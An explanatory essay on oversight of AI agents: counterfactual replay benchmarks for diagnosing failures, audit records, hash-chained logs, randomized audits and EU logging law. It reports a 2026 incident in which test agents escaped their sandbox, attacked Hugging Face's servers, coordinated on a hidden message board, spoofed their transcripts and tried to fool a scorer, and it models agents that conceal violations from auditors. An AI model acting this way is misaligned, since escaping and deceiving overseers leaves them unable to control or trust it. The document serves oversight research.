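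An evaluator who credited a diagnosis with every success that followed it would therefore count some that needed no diagnosis. Successful runs can also fail by chance when repeated. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 of them three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. A success also doesn't always mean that the agent has overcome the original problem. In one failed task, the agent had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. On a rerun, it gave the accepted answer, 30 per cent, but admitted that it had relied on general weather patterns because it still lacked the records.

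Intervening once at a suspicious step, with advice about the apparent mistake, repaired 20.15 per cent of failures. Rerunning repaired far fewer, but the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right step and how much came from the advice.

### A placebo for diagnoses

*ReplayRCA* includes a control in its score. It simulates the back office of an online retailer, where agents compensate customers for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated policy, two customers with the same name, or a delivery date written by hand on a photographed slip. A program checks the final state of the records, including refunds to the cent, so no model has to judge the result. The simulation has no randomness, so the software can restore a state by repeating the recorded actions. It verifies that every response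 matches the log exactly.

A *diagnoser* model reads the whole failed run and knows that it failed. It names a step t and one replacement action a′. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue by itself five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, a_t, which serves as the placebo. The difference is the diagnoser's *causal repair*:

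R(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a_t)

Y_j is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails, and k is 5. The software discards or shortens free text in the replacement action, so the diagnoser cannot use that text to send the agent a plan.

As a placebo, the researchers replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step without correcting anything, and the agent still succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time.

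In one 44-step run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It paid the right refunds but sent an incomplete email at step 43. Different models proposed these corrections, among others:

| Proposed correction | Successes with the correction | Successes with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| step 34: look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
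| step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Seven of the 13 models got the result in the first row. The new email always led to success, but the agent also recovered once without it, so the score is 100 − 20 = 80 points. In the third row, the original refund was correct, and changing it ruined a run that the agent could often have rescued. Without the placebo, this harmful correction would have scored zero, the same as a useless one.

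### Half the failures, and no clear winner

The benchmark contains 62 failures, chosen because the agent was unlikely to avoid them by luck. For each one, the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and had succeeded at most once in five when the researchers restarted it at its first irreversible action.

Grok 4.7 had the highest average causal repair, 51.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, 32.3 points. None of the differences between pairs of models was significant after the researchers corrected for the 78 comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired in any continuation.

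The ranking also depended on the settings. The Claude models ran below their maximum reasoning effort. At the maximum, Haiku's score rose to 47.4 points, which would have moved it from last place to fourth. The results are good evidence that current models can often find a useful correction, but the ranking is not a sound basis for a buyer to choose between them.

When the researchers made GPT-6.1 Sol correct the final step of every run, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. They also calculated that GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first instead of eighth if the benchmark had rewarded choosing the same step as most other models. Agreeing with other models about where a run went wrong is therefore a different skill from repairing it.

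### Intervening before the end is known

A diagnoser knows that the run failed. In the benchmark's live track, the supervisor must decide before each irreversible action whether to use its one chance to substitute a different action, without knowing how the run will end. The researchers mixed the 62 failures with 25 runs that would have succeeded without intervention, and deducted 5 points for every intervention.

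Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 29.1 points after the deduction and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, scored 27.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-6.1 Sol scored lowest of the five supervisors, with 18.1.

Four models took both tests. The table compares their causal repair on the 62 failing runs, without the deduction:

| Model | Diagnosing the finished run | Supervising it live | Difference |
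|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 |

Only Sol's difference is statistically significant, with an interval from −23 to −5. (The researchers calculated it from unrounded scores.)

Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs and in only three of the 25 successful ones, so its weakness seems to have been in when and how it intervened rather than in noticing trouble. On the failing runs, 81 per cent of its interventions made the agent read something, compared with 41 to 48 per cent for the other supervisors. In 40 per cent of those runs, it intervened before the step it later named when diagnosing the finished run. The agent would read the document and could then make the same mistake later, when Sol had no intervention left.

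Sol scored 13 points higher than Haiku on explanations but was no better at preventing failures, which is a good reason to test supervisors on live runs before relying on them. This doesn't show that explanation and prevention are generally unrelated skills, since the other three models showed no clear gap. The limit of one intervention also penalises Sol's habit of asking for more reading first, which might do much less harm if a supervisor could step in again.

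The narrower choice of steps in the live track probably does not explain the gap. When Sol diagnosed finished runs, 90 per cent of its valid answers named a step where a live supervisor could also have acted, and those answers averaged 48.2 points. Restricting the diagnosis test to such steps would show whether the narrower choice matters, but the researchers have left that for future work.

### A repair need not be the cause

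If an agent skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, correcting either error can make it succeed. *ReplayRCA* accepts either correction, arguing that an operator mainly wants to know whether a correction works. It adds that a study of *why* agents fail would also need labels of the original causes.

This answer is reasonable for rescuing a single run but weaker for preventing the next failure. Paying the right amount at step 40 helps this customer, but if the agent keeps skipping the policy, the next customer may get the wrong refund. The overseer would do better to turn the earlier correction into a general rule, such as requiring the agent to read the current policy first, and test that rule on many complaints.

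Two steps can also be jointly responsible. Suppose the agent opens the wrong policy 30 per cent of the time, independently skips its final check 30 per cent of the time, and pays a wrong refund only if it does both. In this run it did both. If the agent repeats both steps, the chance of a wrong refund falls from 100 to 9 per cent. If it keeps the first step and repeats only the second, the chance falls to 30 per cent. These falls of 91 and 70 points add up to 161, which is more than the 91 points to be explained.

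Shah divides the responsibility with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory. It averages how much each mistake adds to the chance of a wrong refund when it is held in place before the other mistake and after it. Holding the policy mistake in place first raises the chance from 9 to 30 per cent, and holding it in place second raises the chance from 30 to 100. These increases of 21 and 70 points average 45.5, and the skipped check gets the same share. In an artificial example with these probabilities, the program estimated 44 and 45 points. So far Shah has validated the method only on artificial examples, where the true causes are known.

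Causal repair does not divide responsibility in this way. A diagnoser could correct either mistake, score highly, and never mention the other.

The opposite problem arises when a run contains several mistakes, each enough to make it fail. Replacing one action may then not fix the run, even if the diagnosis is good. In *ReplayRCA*, the average causal repair was 73.5 points for failures where the agent had missed both a refund and an email, which often result from the same oversight. It was only 13.4 points where the program had found three or more kinds of error. *ReplayRCA* suggests that independent mistakes explain why no model repaired some of the failures. It allows only one correction because that makes the score easier to interpret, but says later versions could allow more.

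### Stronger agents and less obedient worlds

All 62 failures came from small models, 41 of them from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The authors argue that others can collect new failures as agents improve. But when they tried this with a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, 210 attempts produced only three repeated failures, and in all three the agent usually succeeded when restarted. Strong agents' rare failures may be due more to chance, in which case there may be no habitual mistake for a diagnoser to find.

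The authors also expect the protocol to work in any environment that someone can restore and check automatically, but they have not demonstrated this outside their simulation. Exact restoration is harder than it looks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference. Even without this correction, the final results were the same in all 24 cases. However, a fixed program chose the actions, so the experiment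 does not show how a language model would have reacted to the differences.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found that whether a replay matches the original failure depends on what one compares. They replayed 71 failures from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the recorded settings, 42 replays matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. When printed output was excluded, the figures were 66 and 70, so much of the gap came from differences in printed text. But in one case, two restorations that had passed every check produced different database entries after the same password-reset request. A restored state can therefore be accurate enough for some continuations but not others.

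Outside a simulation, other people's systems also change. In one of SymTrace's replays, Wikipedia's servers refused a request they had answered in the original run. An overseer who tries both actions from the same restored copy can still compare them fairly, even if the copy is imperfect. Suppose the courier has changed its prices since the shop's agent failed. Running five continuations with each action would show which works better at today's prices, but not whether the correction would have saved the original order.

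## What records let an outsider check an agent's decisions

Nobody can replay a failure unless the operator saved the run's state beforehand. Customers, regulators and independent investigators usually arrive after the failure, so they can answer only the questions the surviving records cover.

### Four kinds of record

Take the missing item with a battery again, which the post will not carry. The agent gives a £20 refund instead of sending a replacement by courier for £22. The shop could have kept any of these records, each of which includes the contents of the one above it:

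| Kind of record | What it adds | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|---|
| actions only | a £20 refund to this customer at 14:02 | what the agent did, and when |
| inputs and permissions | the order, the policy and prices the agent saw, its tools and its spending limit | whether it was allowed to pay, and what else it could have done |
| stated options and reasons | a note comparing £20 with £22 | what the agent wrote about the courier, and whether its figures were right |
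| restorable state | saved files and memory, the exact model and its settings | what the agent does if the courier's price changes |

An auditor who has only a record of the agent's actions can check a refund against the bank's records but cannot tell whether it was sensible or careless. The auditor also needs to know the agent's permissions, because an action was an alternative only if the agent could have taken it. If a shop had switched off the courier tool, it would be unfair to blame the agent for not using it. The auditor also needs the inputs the agent saw. If a courier changes its prices after the agent decides, an auditor who looks them up later will judge the agent by prices it never saw.

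If the recorded inputs are accurate, an auditor can work out what would have happened if the agent had chosen the courier, even if the agent never considered it. The agent's note is evidence that it did consider the courier, although written reasoning can leave out the real cause of a decision. If the auditor can restore the agent's state, they can test the note by changing the courier's price and running the agent again.

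A restorable state is the hardest of these records to provide because it includes the model. A company that rents its model from another can save every file and still be unable to repeat the run once the provider retires the model.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 report on agents that work across organisations, points out that such agents plan and deliberate in many separate contexts, so no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. If one agent checks the policy and another pays the refund, the shop needs to record the same case number in both logs to connect them.

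### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when some of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Investigators had to reconstruct what the agents had done, using different records to answer different questions.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) uses records of the agents' actions to build a technical timeline of the attack, covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents operated from a compromised code sandbox elsewhere on the internet, and Hugging Face retrieved only some of the sandbox's logs. It matched these with its own logs and used an AI model to decipher most of the agents' encrypted commands.

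When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had more than 17,000 recorded events. These were enough to reconstruct how the agents got in, but the company still did not know which model was behind them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a day after it detected suspicious activity on its own systems.

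METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of an unauthorised message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

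The transcripts also changed the likely explanation for the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had already worked out how to generate the test answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained them. Hugging Face's earlier finding had suggested that the agents wanted to steal the answers, because the only customer content they accessed was a set of solutions to the test. An outsider with only a log of commands could hardly have told these two motives apart.

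The investigators also tested how complete their records were. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. Some of the missing records were lost when containers, the isolated environments the agents ran in, were reset. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated these and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

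Some of the surviving entries were false because agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found clear evidence of such spoofing in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. The spoofing they found was all small and obvious, but they could not rule out that they had missed more skilful examples.

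The investigators could not establish how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Both questions fell outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. They also could not question the main model or run it again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data. An investigator who has only an agent's written output cannot test how it would have acted in other circumstances.

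### An unaltered log can still be incomplete

A *hash chain* makes it possible to detect changes to a log. It uses a hash function H, which turns any text into a short code. Finding two texts with the same code is so difficult that, in practice, nobody can do it. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the log's entries, the shop computes

h₁ = H(e₁) and hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

where ‖ means that the program joins the two pieces of text together. Each code therefore depends on every entry so far.

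Suppose the second entry records a £200 refund, and somebody later changes it to £20. Its code changes, and so does every code after it. An auditor who kept the original final code can recompute the chain and see that the final code no longer matches. But if only the shop has the codes, it can alter the entry, recompute that entry's code and all the later ones, and present a consistent chain. It could also cut off the last ten entries, because a shortened chain is still valid.

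The shop therefore needs a witness it does not control. For example, it could send its latest code every hour to a regulator or an independent company, which would record the time. The code reveals nothing about the customers. Afterwards, the shop cannot change or remove earlier entries without creating a mismatch, and it cannot show different logs to different auditors.

Even so, the chain covers only what was entered in the log. If the agent pays a refund through a route that the logging program doesn't monitor, the log has no entry for it, yet every code is still correct. A spoofed command would also pass, because the chain would preserve the false entry. To find a missing refund, an auditor has to compare the log with another record, such as the bank's list of payments, which might show three refunds where the log shows two.

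Outsiders may obtain a record of an agent's activity by luck. During the Hugging Face attack, agents stored working files in two public repositories that a security company happened to be monitoring. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that the company catalogued 544 files and retrieved 510. The files covered less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

It is safer to plan for an agent that might alter its log. In its experiments on cheating, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) recorded every action outside the agents' container, where the agents could not reach the log. A shop whose agent makes payments could send them all through a separate program that records each request before passing it to the bank. This works only if the agent has no other way to pay.

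### Audits that make violations harder to see

Auditors cannot examine every decision, so they may check a random sample. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) model an agent that can break the rules and spend effort hiding it. They find that stronger auditing deters some violations but leads the agent to hide the rest better.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an agent loses 100 points if an audit finds a violation, and an audit always finds one unless the agent hides the evidence. Hiding it takes 5 points of effort and reduces the chance of detection to one in five.

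| | 5% of decisions audited | 20% of decisions audited |
|---|---|---|
| expected cost of violating openly | 5 | 20 |
| expected cost of violating and hiding it | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| agents that violate | those that gain more than 5 | those that gain more than 9 |
| do they hide it? | no | yes |
| share of violations caught | 5% | 4% |

Quadrupling the audits deters agents that would gain between 5 and 9 points. But the remaining violators now hide what they do, so the auditor catches a smaller share of them. An overseer who looked only at that share might think the extra audits were useless, while one who looked only at the number of cases caught might think violations had almost stopped.

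Rare audits can still deter every agent in the model if the penalty is large enough. The economist Gary Becker made the same point about human crime in 1968, but people can lose only what they own. An AI agent's developer writes its objective and can set the penalty at any size. If no agent can gain more than 50 points from a violation, auditing one decision in a thousand deters them all when the penalty is 250,000 points. An agent then loses 250 points on average by violating openly and 5 + 50 = 55 by hiding the violation, both more than it could gain.

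This result also requires that some evidence survive the agent's attempt to hide it. If the agent could erase all the evidence with 5 points of effort, it would expect to lose only those 5 points for a violation, however large the penalty. The agent must also be unable to learn in advance which decisions the auditor will check, or it will just behave well in those. *Blindfold* (2026) describes a way to keep this secret, in which an audited run computes the auditor's result while a separate, unaudited run produces everything the agent sees.

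Where an agent can erase the evidence, Gans and Holden recommend making concealment harder or violations less rewarding. One way to make violations less rewarding is to give credit for stopping. Suppose a task is impossible, and an agent gets 50 points for appearing to complete it and nothing for giving up. If it instead got 46 points for correctly reporting that the task was impossible, cheating would gain it only 4 more, too little to make hiding it worthwhile. This is relevant to the Hugging Face case because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the targets in that test could not be exploited in the required way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

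The paper presents a theoretical model and, as Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* notes, does not test the controls in a working company. Its weakest assumption is probably the enormous penalty. If the penalty applies to only one violation in a thousand, an agent that learns from experience might never incur it during training, and then have no reason to avoid it.

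### Questioning the decision program

An outsider who has the program that made a decision and an accurate log of its inputs can do more than replay a few alternatives. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that lets an investigator question a program roughly as a lawyer questions a witness.

The tool uses *symbolic execution*, which runs the program with symbols instead of particular values and works out which conditions lead to each output. A *solver* then checks whether any values satisfy a given set of conditions. The investigator can ask what the program did, what it *might* have done in some range of circumstances, and what it *would* have done in all of them.

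For the item with a battery, the log becomes a list of equations:

refund = 20 ∧ goods = 10 ∧ courier = 12 ∧ battery = true

To find out whether the courier's price mattered, the investigator replaces *courier = 12* with *0 ≤ courier ≤ 12* and asks the solver whether the program would give a refund at every price in that range. If the program follows a rule to refund all orders under £25, the solver proves that it would. If the program compares costs, the solver finds a counterexample, such as a courier price of £9, which would bring the cost of a replacement down to £19. With replay, the investigator would have to try each price separately.

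Judson and colleagues use a car crash to show why such questions matter. A self-driving car without the right of way entered a junction because another car was signalling a turn. The other car went straight on, and they collided. The self-driving car might have been reasonable, impatient, or designed to cause crashes, perhaps for insurance fraud. Two questions separate these possibilities:

| Type of car | Might it have stayed put if the signal had been different? | If it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling, would it have waited? |
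|---|---|---|
| reasonable | yes | no |
| impatient | no | no |
| designed to cause crashes | no | yes |

A car that drives reasonably and a car designed to cause crashes could give the same explanation for going straight on, that it would probably not cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. An investigator who had only these explanations could not tell the two cars apart.

The proof's reliability depends on the log and the conditions that the investigator chooses. If someone has falsified the log, the solver will correctly analyse a situation that never occurred. The method also needs much more computing power than ordinary testing. Judson and colleagues tried it on a simulated car and a small medical program, and applying it to a language model with billions of weights would be far harder. In the shop, the method would be most useful for checking the ordinary software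 around the model, such as the spending limit or the rule about cheap orders.

### What European law requires

An operator may have no reason to keep records for outsiders unless the law requires it. The European Union's AI Act requires such records for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The shop's complaints agent would normally not count as high-risk.

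Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system after its release. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use their systems to keep any logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

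Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. It must also let them stay aware of their own tendency to trust a machine too much.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

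None of these articles explicitly requires a record of the alternatives a system considered. Article 12 is most specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, and the input data that led to a match, but need not include the data from searches that found nobody. A recruitment system could probably meet the logging requirement by recording its inputs and recommendations, even if the log did not show which other candidates it nearly recommended or why it ranked them lower. Article 14 lets a person reject a recommendation but does not require the system to show what else it considered.

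### The case against recording everything

The obvious remedy is to require operators to keep every input, line of reasoning and saved state, but one objection is cost. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the main reason for using agents, their ability to work by themselves. Reading the records also costs money. METR's investigators used about $400,000 of AI processing in six days.

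Privacy is another objection. A restorable state, like an archive of rejected branches, can contain customers' addresses and passwords, and sending it to another company for analysis would expose them further. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. It switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company.

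Customers may also have a legal right to have their data deleted, but deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. The shop can instead keep each address in a separate file and enter in the log only the hash of the address joined to a long random number. It can then delete the address and the number without breaking the chain. Without the random number, somebody could hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match.

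Reviewers' attention may be the tightest limit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents produce actions and intermediate results faster than people can meaningfully review them. A record can also reach a reviewer without changing what happens, as it did at OpenAI. On 27 June, nearly two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents using a software store as a message board, and the response team advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

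AI can read far more than people can, but somebody still has to check its findings. METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and in one early case it missed a large amount of data. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Hall and Thompson (2026) start from this doubt in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, which studies AI auditors.

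False alarms use up reviewers' attention. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) argue in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* that when human reviewers are scarce, an AI monitor's false alarms matter as much as how much it detects. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, ten of them bad, and a monitor flags nine of the bad ones and 2 per cent of the good ones, for a total of about 209 alarms. If staff have time to check only 50, chosen at random, they will find about two bad decisions. If the monitor flagged only 0.2 per cent of the good decisions, there would be about 29 alarms, and staff could check them all and find all nine bad decisions.

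These objections are reasons not to keep everything, but the shop could still keep more than a list of actions. Inputs and permissions take up little space, so the shop could record them for every complaint. It could also save a restorable state before each large refund and before a random sample of other decisions, then delete each saved state after a few months if nobody has questioned the decision. The shop should hide from the agent which decisions are in the sample, for the same reason it should hide the timing of audits.
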